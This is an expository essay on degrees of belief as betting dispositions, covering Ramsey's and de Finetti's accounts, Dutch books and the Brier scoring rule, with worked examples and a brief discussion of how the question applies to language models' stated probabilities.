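# Degrees of belief as betting dispositions, and whether stating a probability is an act

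## Credences, bets, and the difference between holding a belief and reporting it

A degree of belief, or credence, is how confident an agent is that a proposition is true. A proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as that it will rain at noon tomorrow. By convention, credences run from 0 to 1. An agent with credence 1 in rain is certain that it will rain, an agent with credence 0 is certain that it will not, and an agent with credence 1/2 is completely undecided. Since the 1920s, philosophers, statisticians and economists have tried to work out what these numbers measure, and many have looked for the answer in the prices at which a person would buy or sell a bet on the proposition.

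When a person says she is 70 per cent sure of rain, she seems to describe her state of mind, much as she might report a headache. But if her confidence consists in the bets or trade-offs she would accept, naming the number is closer to quoting a price, which people do for reasons and can do dishonestly. Whether she has described a state of mind or made a choice depends on what a credence is and on which of several senses of "belief" is meant.

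### Credence, utility and expected value

Credences are often used in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a course text on the subject, gives the example of someone who finds a mushroom that may be a paddy straw, which is delicious, or a death cap, which would kill her. Her credence is 0.8 that it is a paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a death cap. Her utilities are numbers that represent how much she likes or dislikes each outcome: +1 for a good meal, −100 for death and −1 for going hungry.

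To evaluate an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence in the circumstances that would bring it about, and adds the results. Eating the mushroom comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving it comes to −1, since she goes hungry either way. Leaving it is therefore the better choice, even though she thinks it is probably edible.

These sums are expected utilities. The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. It need not be a value that anyone expects to see. For example, the expected value of one roll of a fair die is 3.5. The quantity can be utility, money or anything else that can be expressed as a number. The standard principle of decision theory is that a rational agent chooses an option with the greatest expected utility.

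The mushroom example also shows why it is hard to infer credences from behaviour. An observer who sees the woman walk away cannot tell whether she believed the mushroom was a death cap or merely declined a one-in-five risk of dying, because her choice depended on both her credences and her utilities. To infer the credences alone, an observer has to know the utilities or hold them fixed, traditionally by using a bet for money.

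### The unit bet and the betting rate

A unit bet on a proposition pays £1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose Ann has credence 0.8 that it will rain at noon tomorrow and, for now, that she cares only about money and values every pound equally. A unit bet on rain then has an expected payoff for her of 0.8 × £1 + 0.2 × £0 = £0.80. At a price of £0.70, she would gain £0.30 if it rains and lose £0.70 if it stays dry, so her expected gain from buying the bet is 0.8 × £0.30 − 0.2 × £0.70 = £0.10.

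Ann could also sell a unit bet, which means she receives the price now and owes the buyer £1 if it rains. Selling at £0.70 would be a bad deal for her, and selling at £0.90 would be a good one.

| Price of a unit bet on rain | Ann's expected gain from buying | Ann's expected gain from selling |
|---|---|---|
| £0.70 | +£0.10 | −£0.10 |
| £0.80 | £0 | £0 |
| £0.90 | −£0.10 | +£0.10 |

At £0.80, Ann has no reason to prefer buying or selling a bet that pays £1 if it rains. Selling it leaves her exactly where buying a £1 bet on dry weather for £0.20 would: £0.20 poorer if it rains and £0.80 richer if it does not. She remains indifferent if the price and prize grow in proportion, as with a bet that costs £40 and pays £50. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, call a bet fair for an agent if she is willing either to buy it or to sell it, and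 they define her betting rate for a proposition as the price of a fair bet divided by the prize. Ann's betting rate for rain is therefore 0.8.

So far the reasoning has run from credence to price. The betting interpretation reverses this by identifying an agent's credence in a proposition with her betting rate for it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to measuring mass. The number people assign to the mass of a lump of iron depends on their unit, so the same lump can be 2 in kilograms or 2000 in grams. They can measure mass because heavier things behave differently from lighter ones, for instance on a balance. A community could pick one lump as its standard and stipulate that an object has a mass of two kilograms if it balances against two copies of that lump. On the betting interpretation, offering Ann bets at various prices is like adding weights to the pan, the £1 prize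 is the standard lump, and the price at which she is indifferent is the point of balance.

The definition rests on two assumptions, one of which is that there is exactly one such price. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out, a person may refuse to bet at all, or the most she would pay for a bet may be less than the least she would sell it for.

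The other is that money measures what the agent wants. Daniel Bernoulli, an eighteenth-century Swiss mathematician, observed that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man, and he proposed that the utility of a sum of money is its logarithm. Suppose this is true of someone who owns only £1, has credence 1/2 in rain, and can buy a unit bet on rain for £0.40. Her expected gain in money is £0.10, as Ann's was. But her expected utility if she buys the bet is half of log 1.6 plus half of log 0.6, or about −0.02, whereas keeping her pound gives her log 1, which is 0. She should therefore refuse the bet, and it would be wrong to infer from her refusal that her credence is below 0.4. For this reason, careful statements of the betting interpretation, including the encyclopedia's, put both price and prize in units of utility.

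### State, disposition, bet and report

When we talk about how strongly someone believes something, the word "belief" can refer to four different things. The first is the inner state, whatever it is, that makes Ann fairly confident of rain. The second is her disposition to choose, which is what she would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. Ann may never meet a bookmaker and still be disposed to pay up to £0.80 for a bet on rain, just as a glass that nobody drops is still fragile. The third is the act of betting, which happens at a particular time and moves money. The fourth is the report, the act of saying or writing "80 per cent".

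A person's confidence, willingness to bet, actual bets and stated probability can all agree, which makes it easy to mistake them for a single thing. Suppose Ann is confident of rain. She would pay up to £0.80 for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, she buys it at £0.70, and when a friend asks, she says "80 per cent".

A gambler can state a credence she does not hold, and even place a bet that fits the false statement. Suppose her credence that a certain horse will win is 0.8, and the other gamblers respect her judgement and set their prices by hers. She tells them her credence is 0.5. To make this convincing, she sells one of them, for £0.50, a bet that pays £1 if the horse wins. She values that bet at £0.80, so she expects to lose £0.30 on the sale. The others lower their prices, and a friend then buys a hundred of the same bets for her at £0.55 each. She expects to gain £25 on these, or £24.70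 after subtracting the loss on the first bet.

Her credence stayed at 0.8 all afternoon, but she reported 50 per cent. The others also watched her make a bet that a person with credence 0.5 could accept, so the bet misled them just as her words did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can misrepresent their opinions, or feign opinions they lack, by placing bets, perhaps to exploit someone else's inconsistent prices.

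Her dispositions to bet depended on the circumstances. With a stranger she had no reason to mislead, she would have refused to sell the bet for less than £0.80, but in front of her rivals she was willing to sell it for £0.50. These dispositions correspond to different numbers, so "her disposition to bet" identifies a credence only once someone has specified the circumstances.

A case from the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson shows a sharper difference between having a credence and being disposed to bet. In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) remarks that someone who refuses on religious grounds to bet may still have credences, such as a high credence that people who bet go to hell. This person would not buy or sell a bet at any price, so they have no betting rate. They may have other dispositions, and would presumably warn a friend away from the racecourse.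 Philosophers disagree about whether a credence is anything more than these wider dispositions.

The wording of a reported probability can leave open what the number describes. "There is a 70 per cent chance of rain" may describe the speaker's confidence, the weather, or how strongly the evidence points to rain. Williamson finds a similar difference in statements without numbers. A speaker can use "Probably she is in Spain" to make a guarded statement about where the woman is, while "It is probable that she is in Spain" is an unguarded statement about a probability.

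He also separates credence from outright belief, which is all-or-nothing. His example is Lottie, who holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She knows her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing and bets accordingly, but she is cautious and doesn't form the belief that it will lose. When the ticket wins, nothing she believed turns out to be false, so her credence of 0.9999 was not a belief that she would lose. In the chapters that follow, "credence" means the graded attitude, and "stated probability" means a number that someone says or writes.

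### The main accounts of what a credence is

Frank Ramsey held in 1926 that a degree of belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on a proposition, so that probability measures "belief qua basis of action". Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the rate she would name if she had to set a price for bets on it or, in his later work, as the forecast she would give if a scoring rule penalised her for inaccuracy. Interpretationists hold that an agent's credences are the probabilities that, paired with some set of utilities, make the best sense of her dispositions as those of a roughly rational agent. David Lewis defended one form of this view. Primitivists hold that credence is a basic state that normally helps to guide choices but cannot be defined in terms of bets or preferences.

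These accounts start from different items on the list of four. Ramsey starts from the disposition to bet. De Finetti starts from a price that the agent has to name, which is partly a report and partly an offer. Lewis starts from the whole pattern of an agent's dispositions, in which a single bet or statement matters little, and primitivism starts from the inner state.

Philosophers have not settled what a credence is. Ray Buchanan and Sinan Dogramaci proposed in 2026 that to have credence 0.7 in rain is to believe outright that the probability of rain is 0.7, and that whether this belief is true depends on the evidence available to whoever assesses it. Schwarz rejects the proposal in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*. He prefers to start with comparisons, such as being more confident of rain than of snow. If enough of a person's comparisons fit together in the right way, a single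 set of numbers represents them all. Miriam Bowen gave a new defence of this idea in 2026. Schwarz adds that explaining what "more confident" means would eventually require an appeal to dispositions to act, which is close to where Ramsey began.

### Why the question arises for language models

For most of its history, this question was about people. It now also applies to language models, which can both compute and state probabilities. A language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are called its next-token distribution. If a user asks how likely rain is, the model may also state a probability by writing "70 per cent". This number need not match a probability in the distribution, or even concern the same proposition, because the distribution gives probabilities for pieces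 of text, while "70 per cent" is, on its face, a probability of rain.

Either number might pass for the model's degree of belief. The next-token distribution is internal, like a state, but it also governs which words the model produces, so it looks like a tendency to act. The written "70 per cent" has the form of a report. Researchers can also offer the model bets and check whether it accepts those worth taking at its stated probability. Anyone who calls the model's probabilities its choices or its beliefs has to say which number they mean, and needs an account of credence on which that description could be true.

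## Ramsey: degree of belief as readiness to act

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, died in 1930 at twenty-six. The following year R. B. Braithwaite published an essay Ramsey had written in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* treats the essay as the founding work of subjectivism, the family of views on which probabilities are degrees of belief.

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey wanted to show that the laws of probability are laws of consistency for people who are less than certain. If someone believes to degree 2/3 that it will rain, consistency requires her to believe to degree 1/3 that it will not. But this rule is empty unless there is such a thing as believing something to degree 2/3, so Ramsey had to explain what a degree of belief is and how, at least in principle, someone could measure it.

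The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that probability is a logical relation between propositions, which people can sometimes perceive and which determines how confident it is reasonable to be. Ramsey replied that he perceived no such relation. To judge how probable one proposition made another, he imagined knowing only the first and guessed how confident he would then be of the second.

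### Why Ramsey rejected feeling as the measure

Ramsey thought it was plainly false that a belief's degree is the intensity of the feeling of conviction that comes with it. People have hardly any feeling about many of their firmest beliefs, such as that the floor will hold them up, because they take them for granted.

He added that even if people could measure such feelings, the results would be of little use in a theory of probability. He believed the only possible unit for a feeling was the smallest difference a person can notice. The step from a belief of degree 1/3 to one of degree 1/2 is as large as the step from 2/3 to 5/6, but he saw no reason why the two should contain the same number of noticeable changes. But a belief of degree 2/3 is clearly connected with a willingness to bet at 2 to 1.

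Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, thinks Ramsey dismissed the measurement of feelings too quickly, since in 1921 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a sophisticated theory for measuring sensations. Wiener's work weakens Ramsey's argument about units, but not his observation that people can be sure of something and feel nothing.

Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, which he described loosely as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Bertrand Russell had objected to such theories on the grounds that people believe many things in passing that never lead them to act. Ramsey answered that a belief need only be one that would lead someone to act in suitable circumstances, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it. He rarely thought about his own belief that the earth is round, but it would have guided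 him whenever it was relevant.

Russell had also argued that a belief cannot differ from other ideas only in its effects, because if they were otherwise identical, their effects would be identical too. Ramsey accepted this and supposed there was some underlying difference, perhaps even one of feeling, but he didn't think anyone needed to know what it was. Physicists had measured electric currents by how far they deflected a magnetic needle when they could only guess what a current was.

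Suppes agrees that beliefs have a causal role but thinks it is scientifically unsatisfactory to study only their effects. He points out that James Clerk Maxwell was not content to leave electricity as an unknown cause, and he thinks a theory of belief should also explain how to tell a belief from an idle fancy. Suppes is right that Ramsey left much unexplained, but this doesn't show that Ramsey was measuring the wrong thing, since physicists measured electric current soundly before anyone knew what it was.

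### Money bets and the traveller at the crossroads

The traditional way to measure someone's belief was to offer her a bet and find the lowest odds she would accept. Ramsey called this method "fundamentally sound" but thought it inexact. The odds someone accepts depend partly on her wealth, for the reason Bernoulli gave. She may also enjoy or dislike the excitement of gambling, and the offer of a bet may itself change her opinion. Smaller stakes reduce the effect of wealth, but then she may not think the bet is worth the bother.

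He also thought the method was not general enough. To extend it beyond wagers, he relied on the theory that people do whatever they think is most likely to get them what they want, whether that is their own pleasure, someone else's or anything else. He made this precise by supposing that people maximise expected value, and defined an agent's degree of belief in a proposition as the weight she gives it in that calculation. He knew that psychologists had abandoned the theory, but he thought it was close enough to the truth to be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is.

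Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who doesn't know the way but thinks one of the two roads is probably right. He sets off along it and sees someone half a mile away across the fields. Whether he should go over and ask depends on how inconvenient the detour is, how bad it would be to continue on the wrong road, and how confident he is. The surer he is of his road, the shorter the detour he will be willing to make to check.

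Let p be his credence that he is on the right road. Let r be the value to him of arriving by the right road and w the value of arriving by the wrong one, and let f(x) be the cost of a detour of length x. Suppose that the stranger is sure to know the way. The two options then have these expected values:

- Carrying on without asking: pr + (1 − p)w.
- Going to ask: r − f(x).

Asking is better when r − f(x) is greater than pr + (1 − p)w. Rearranged, this condition is f(x) < (1 − p)(r − w). In other words, the cost of the detour has to be less than the chance that he is on the wrong road multiplied by what he would lose by being on it. At the longest detour worth making, d, the two sides are equal:

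f(d) = (1 − p)(r − w), and therefore p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

Suppose that arriving by the right road is worth 10 to the traveller, arriving by the wrong road is worth 2, and each quarter of a mile of detour reduces the value to him by 1. Then r − w is 8.

| Longest detour he would make | Cost of the detour | His credence that he is on the right road |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a mile | 1 | 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 |
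| Half a mile | 2 | 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 |
| One mile | 4 | 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 |

The table stops at one mile because a traveller who is less than half confident in one of two roads should take the other.

Ramsey also explained the calculation by imagining the same choice repeated. To believe a proposition to degree 3/4 is to act as one would if one had to repeat the action four times and the proposition were true on three of them. If the traveller carries on each time, he gets 10 three times and 2 once, for a total of 32. If he goes half a mile to ask each time, he gets 10 − 2 = 8 four times, which is also 32, so he has no reason to prefer either course.

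The traveller's willingness to walk half a mile and no further fixes his credence at 0.75, even though he makes no wager, states no probability and may never have heard of probability theory. Ramsey thought that people are in a sense betting all their lives. Someone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run, and would stay at home if she were not confident enough that it would.

### How Ramsey replaced money with a scale of value

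The crossroads formula requires numbers for r, w and f(d). If they are not sums of money, they have to come from the traveller's preferences. But as in the mushroom example, his preferences among uncertain options also depend on his credences, which the formula is supposed to reveal. Ramsey solved this by starting with a credence he could identify without measuring any values.

Suppose Ann prefers a concert ticket to a cinema ticket, and someone is about to toss a coin. She can choose to receive the concert ticket on heads and the cinema ticket on tails, or the other way round. If she thought one side was more likely, she would want the concert ticket on that side. So if she is indifferent between the two arrangements, her credence in heads must be 1/2, however strongly she prefers the concert.

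The inference could fail if the prizes depended on something that mattered to her. For example, suppose they depended on whether it rained, and the concert was outdoors. She might then want the concert ticket to go with dry weather even if she thought rain and dry weather were equally likely. To rule this out, Ramsey required an *ethically neutral* proposition. A proposition is ethically neutral if any two possible courses of the world that differ only in whether it is true are equally good in the agent's eyes. The term does not concern morality, since Ramsey used "good" and "bad" only for what a person desires or wants to avoid.

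Ramsey next used an ethically neutral proposition believed to degree 1/2 to compare differences in value. Suppose that Ann is indifferent between these two options:

- α if the coin lands heads and δ if it lands tails.
- β if the coin lands heads and γ if it lands tails.

Since each side of the coin has a weight of 1/2, ½α + ½δ must equal ½β + ½γ. It follows that α − β = γ − δ, so the difference in value between α and β equals that between γ and δ.

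Comparisons like this are enough to construct a scale. Suppose we assign 10 to a concert ticket and 0 to getting nothing. If Ann is indifferent between a cinema ticket and a coin toss for the concert ticket or nothing, the cinema ticket is halfway between them, at 5. Anything she values the same as a coin toss between the concert ticket and the cinema ticket is at 7.5. By continuing to halve the intervals, an experimenter could get as close as they liked to any other point, such as 7.

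With this scale, Ramsey could define a credence in any proposition. Suppose that an agent is indifferent between α for certain and an option that gives her β if p is true and γ if p is false. If x is her credence in p, then α = xβ + (1 − x)γ, and solving for x gives Ramsey's definition:

credence in p = (α − γ)/(β − γ).

Let p be the proposition that it will rain. If the three values are 7, 10 and 0, Ann's credence in rain is (7 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.7. The choice of scale does not affect the result. Doubling every number and adding 3 would give values of 17, 23 and 3, and a credence of 14/20, which is still 0.7.

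The proposition no longer has to be ethically neutral. But β must be an outcome in which it rains and γ one in which it does not, so that their values already include whatever Ann likes or dislikes about rain.

The laws of probability follow from these definitions and the conditions Ramsey placed on an agent's preferences. For example, Ann's credence that it will not rain is (7 − 10)/(0 − 10) = 0.3, and her credence that it will rain is 0.7, so the two add up to 1. Ramsey argued that if someone's degrees of belief broke these laws, her choices would depend on the form in which the options were presented, and a cunning bettor could make her lose whatever happened.

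Critics have doubted whether any ethically neutral propositions exist. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, points out that Ramsey's definition of them presupposes logical atomism. Few philosophers now accept this theory, which holds that all propositions are built from the simplest, "atomic" ones.

Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, raises another problem. If someone has promised Ann a concert ticket for heads, she cares how the coin lands. So no proposition can be neutral with respect to every prospect, including such conditional promises. Bradley proposes counting a proposition as neutral if it makes no difference to how much the agent wants any other proposition to be true. He concedes that perhaps no proposition meets even this condition perfectly, but thinks some come close enough for such an idealised method.

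Elliott instead proves several theorems that keep the main features of Ramsey's approach without relying on ethical neutrality in any problematic way. If either repair works, the objection affects one step of Ramsey's measurement but not his general approach.

### Whether Ramsey makes a probability report an act

Ramsey defines degree of belief by which options an agent would choose, and statements of probability play no part in the definition. His close connection between belief and action therefore does not imply that stating a probability is an act of the same kind as making a bet. The traveller's credence is 0.75 whether or not he could put a number on it. Ramsey also attributed beliefs to animals that cannot speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant past experiences, and so believes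 that such caterpillars are poisonous.

Ramsey considered how people know how strongly they believe something. He thought that in many cases their judgement is really about how they would act in hypothetical circumstances. If so, when the traveller says "I'm 75 per cent sure", he is making a claim about himself comparable to "I'd go half a mile to check, but no further", and that claim can be false. Suppose he then won't go even a sixteenth of a mile, a detour with a disadvantage of only 0.25. By the crossroads formula, his credence must be at least 1 − 0.25/8, or about 0.97. On Ramsey's account, the traveller's refusal to make the detour is better evidence of his credence than the number he gave.

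Saying "75 per cent" is an act in the ordinary sense that all speech is. Ramsey's theory of action should therefore apply to it, so people will say what they expect to get them what they want. The gambler's credence of 0.8, together with her desire for better prices, explains why she told her rivals that her credence was 0.5. Her statement resulted from both her credence and her desires, so it cannot be identical with her credence.

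Under Ramsey's pragmatism about meaning, stating a probability is still distinct from acting on it. He wrote in 1927 that the meaning of a sentence depends on the actions to which asserting it would lead. On this view, what someone means by "it will probably rain" is related to actions like taking an umbrella, which is a different act from saying the sentence.

A stronger reason to think that Ramsey needs reports comes from the options in his procedure. They include entire courses of the world, and he imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty" who could offer them. A real experimenter cannot offer someone sunshine if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails, and a subject who thought otherwise would, as Richard Jeffrey objected, already have changed her beliefs. Bradley compares three ways of finding out a person's credences:

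- The experimenter asks her to introspect and report them.
- The experimenter offers her options and records her choices, a method that Bradley says would work as well on earthworms as on philosophers.
- The experimenter asks her which of various possibilities she would prefer to be true.

Ramsey rejected the first method, and his procedure looks like the second. Bradley argues that Ramsey could have adopted the third, which doesn't require anyone to believe in an all-powerful experimenter. The third method would make Ramsey's procedure depend on what the subject says, but she would report only her preferences. The experimenter would calculate her credences from them, even if she had never thought of her confidence in rain as 0.7.

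### The operationalist and functionalist readings, and the note of 1929

It is harder to say whether Ramsey thought a credence was anything more than the pattern of choices from which an experimenter would calculate it. He wrote that the degree of a belief has "no precise meaning unless we specify more exactly how it is to be measured". Elliott takes this as evidence that Ramsey sympathized with operationalism, the view that a scientific concept is defined by the procedure for measuring it. On this reading, to say that Ann has a credence of 0.7 in rain means more or less that Ramsey's procedure would give the result 0.7. Credences would then obey the laws of probability because the procedure can only produce numbers that do.

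Elliott also describes a functionalist reading, which he considers more charitable. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. On this reading, a credence is a state that combines with an agent's desires to produce her choices, and Ramsey's theorem specifies how they combine. Bradley denies that Ramsey was an operationalist. He argues that Ramsey saw that devising a way to measure belief requires already having a fairly rich idea of what belief is and how it behaves.

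The essay contains evidence for both readings. Ramsey's remark about measurement comes from a comparison with time. Physicists had assumed that all proper ways of measuring the interval between two events would give the same result. Einstein showed that they need not, and Ramsey concluded that the interval was not an exact notion. He thought the same was true of degrees of belief, although different methods would agree well enough for most purposes.

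Although this sounds like operationalism, the essay as a whole fits the functionalist reading better. Ramsey called beliefs causes of action and compared them to an electric current whose nature was unknown. He also criticised money bets as inexact, which would make little sense if there were nothing for them to measure. The state he describes may not, however, have a perfectly precise degree.

If an agent's preferences are too disorderly for Ramsey's procedure to yield any numbers, an operationalist would have to say that she has no degrees of belief, but a functionalist could say that she has states that play roughly the right role in guiding her actions, even if no exact number describes them. Neither reading makes stating a probability part of having a credence.

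In his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced the essay's psychological reading of probability with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. In 1926, when he wrote the essay, he would have said that Ann's credence of 0.7 in rain measures something in her that helps to cause her preferences. On the later reading, 0.7 is the weight that rain must have if her preferences are to be consistent with maximising expected utility, given the values 7, 10 and 0, and she need not have any inner quantity that corresponds to it.

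Rushing (2023), in *Decision and Theories in Ramsey's Philosophy*, notes that Ramsey intended to write a book centred on a revised version of his decision theory. In Rushing's reconstruction, degrees of belief represent an agent's preferences over gambles. On this view, if Ann said her credence in rain was 0.7, she would be describing how a set of her preferences fit together, and she could get the description wrong.

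## De Finetti: probability as a price or forecast the agent must name

An observer can work out how confident Ramsey's traveller is from how far he is willing to walk, so the traveller never has to state a number. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who also worked in insurance, had the person state the number herself and penalized her if it was a poor one. He said he had written out the foundations of his theory by April 1928. According to *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000), de Finetti seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937.

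De Finetti held that objective probability does not exist. In his view, a coin has no true probability of landing heads for people to estimate, only the probabilities that different people give it. He therefore needed a way to determine Ann's probability for rain by examining Ann rather than the weather.

### The betting bank

De Finetti (1931), in *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad*, the Spanish translation of an Italian essay, imagined someone who has to run a betting bank. She sets a price for a ticket that pays one lira if a certain event occurs. She must then buy or sell as many tickets as the public wants at that price. De Finetti defined the event's probability for her as this price.

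The scheme, which he used again in a better-known essay of 1937, has three steps:

1. The agent names a price p for a bet on a proposition A.
2. An opponent chooses the stake S, which can be positive or negative.
3. The agent receives S(1 − p) if A is true and −Sp if A is false.

Suppose Ann names 0.7 for rain. If the opponent chooses S = 10, she pays 7 for a ticket worth 10 if it rains, so she gains 3 if it rains and loses 7 if it doesn't. If he chooses S = −10, she sells him that ticket for 7, so she loses 3 if it rains and gains 7 if it doesn't. In 1931 de Finetti wrote the two formulas as the opponent's gains, which makes no difference because S can have either sign.

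Ann has to name her price before she knows the sign of S. Gillies explains why with the example of a share dealer. If a customer says he wants to sell 100 shares, the dealer has a reason to quote a low value, and if he says he wants to buy, a high one. A dealer who doesn't know whether the customer will buy or sell has to quote what he really thinks the shares are worth. Gillies admits that real dealers avoid the problem by quoting one price for buying and another for selling.

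If Ann's credence in rain is 0.7, her expected gain is S × (0.7 − p), so p must be 0.7 for that gain to be zero whatever the opponent does.

This shows that 0.7 is a safe price, but not that it is the best one. Suppose Ann thinks the opponent is as likely to choose S = 10 as S = −10. Her expected gains and losses cancel out at every price, so she can expect to do just as well by naming 0.2. She has a reason to name 0.7 only if she wants a guarantee against an expected loss or suspects that the opponent will pick whichever side is worse for her. So the scheme depends on her being cautious as well as on her not knowing the sign of S.

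De Finetti expected readers to object that the price someone names may reflect a fear or love of risk. He agreed that this would be true of a single bet, but denied it for someone who must accept every bet on either side at her prices. She will lose for certain unless those prices obey the rules of probability. But the rules only govern how her prices relate to one another, so if Ann's credence in rain is 0.7 and caution leads her to price both rain and no rain at 0.5, she still obeys them.

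He also kept the stakes in money. Gillies defends this choice, provided the sums are too small to hurt the agent but large enough to make her think. De Finetti had his students name betting rates for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football. Small stakes would not help, however, if the agent values a lira more when her team loses.

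### Why the prices have to add up

If Ann prices rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.5, the opponent sells her one ticket on each. She pays 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1, so she loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. If she had priced them at 0.6 and 0.3, he would have bought both tickets from her for 0.90, and she would have had to pay him 1.

The same reasoning applies to any number of propositions of which exactly one must be true. If the opponent chooses the same stake S for each, Ann pays S times the sum of her prices and receives S. Her gain is therefore S × (1 − the sum of her prices). If the sum is not 1, the opponent can choose the sign of S that makes her gain negative. Ann can therefore avoid a Dutch book only if her prices add up to 1.

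De Finetti's example is a contest with two Italian competitors, A and B. The banker prices a win for A at 0.60, a win for B at 0.20 and an Italian win at 0.75. A gambler pays 75 lire for a ticket that pays 100 if an Italian wins. He also sells the banker a 100-lire ticket on A for 60 and one on B for 20. If A or B wins, the 100 lire he collects on the first ticket covers what he owes. If neither wins, nobody owes anything, so the gambler keeps 5 lire in every case.

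De Finetti commented that by pricing A at 0.60 and B at 0.20, the banker already committed herself to 0.80 for an Italian win, since anyone could make that bet by combining the two tickets. When she also names 0.75, she has two prices for the same bet. The 5 lire reveal the inconsistency, but it would exist even if no gambler came to the bank.

A similar argument yields the rule for conditional probabilities. Both sides call off a conditional bet if its condition is not met. Suppose Ann's price is 0.5 for rain and 0.4 for thunder on condition that it rains. Her price for rain with thunder should then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If she names 0.3, the opponent can use the following bets, adapted from Gillies's proof.

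| Ann's bets | Rain and thunder | Rain, no thunder | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on rain with thunder for 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Sells a ticket on thunder for 0.40, called off if it stays dry | −0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Sells four-tenths of a ticket on rain for 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Conversely, if Ann's prices obey the laws of probability, nobody can make a Dutch book against her. Suppose again that exactly one of several propositions must be true, and that her prices p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1. The opponent chooses the stakes S₁, S₂ and so on. Ann pays a total of T = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + …, so she gains S₁ − T if the first proposition is true, S₂ − T if the second is true, and so on.

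If we multiply each possible gain by her price for the proposition that would produce it and add the results, the S terms add up to T. The T terms add up to −T because the prices sum to 1, so the total is 0. Since no price is negative, this total is a weighted average of her possible gains, so they cannot all be losses.

For example, suppose she prices rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.4, and the opponent chooses stakes of 10 on rain and −5 on no rain. Then T = 6 − 2 = 4. She gains 6 if it rains and loses 9 if it doesn't. Weighted by her prices, these balance: 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 9 = 0. Bets on broader propositions, such as an Italian win, break down into bets on the separate outcomes, so the proof covers them too.

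De Finetti called a person coherent if no Dutch book can be made against her prices. The two results together show that prices are coherent exactly when they satisfy the probability axioms. He applied coherence only to finitely many bets, and refused to assume that probabilities must also add up over an infinite list of events. Anyone can check a set of stated prices for coherence, including prices that a language model has produced.

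The theorem is about prices. Colin Elliot's *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability* (2019) distinguishes it from the Dutch book argument, which concludes that degrees of belief must also obey the laws of probability. The argument also assumes that a person's degrees of belief are, or at least match, the prices she would name. Someone who rejects this assumption can still accept the theorem.

Coherence also allows Ann many different prices. She may price rain at 0.7 and no rain at 0.3, or rain at 0.01 and no rain at 0.99. De Finetti considered all such opinions equally legitimate logically, and left each person to choose among them using good sense.

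### From the bet to the penalty

De Finetti came to distrust the bets. The people who bet against the agent may know more than she does, or even know the outcome, a difficulty he acknowledged in a note to the 1937 essay.

Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.7 and she has to name a price for one ticket to an opponent who already knows whether it will rain. If it will rain, he buys the ticket from her, and at a price of 0.7 she loses 0.3. If it won't, he sells it to her, and she loses 0.7. Her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she had named a price of 1, she would lose nothing if it rained and 1 if it did not, for an expected loss of 0.3. She therefore does best by pretending to be certain of rain.

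An opponent who knows no more than Ann can also give her a reason to misstate her probability. Suppose hers is 0.7, and she knows that he thinks rain is 90 per cent likely and trades accordingly. If she names 0.89, he will still buy, and she expects to gain 0.19 on each ticket. Colin Elliot argues that the betting definition is often wrong because an agent may be able to anticipate the direction of the bet. In one of his last papers, which Gillies quotes, de Finetti wrote that betting belongs "to the Theory of Games" rather than to probability, and gave this as his reason for turning to proper scoring rules.

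He solved this by removing the opponent. Ann states a number x for rain and receives a penalty equal to the square of her error, which is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it does not. This is a version of the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

Let p now stand for her credence in rain. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x².

Multiplying out the brackets gives x² − 2px + p, which is the same as

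(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on what she says. The first is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when x = p. Her expected penalty is therefore lowest when she states her actual credence, and any other number makes it higher. If her credence is 0.7, her options include these:

| Number Ann states | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
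|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were simply the size of her error, she would be in the same position as when she faced the opponent who knew the outcome. Her average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.

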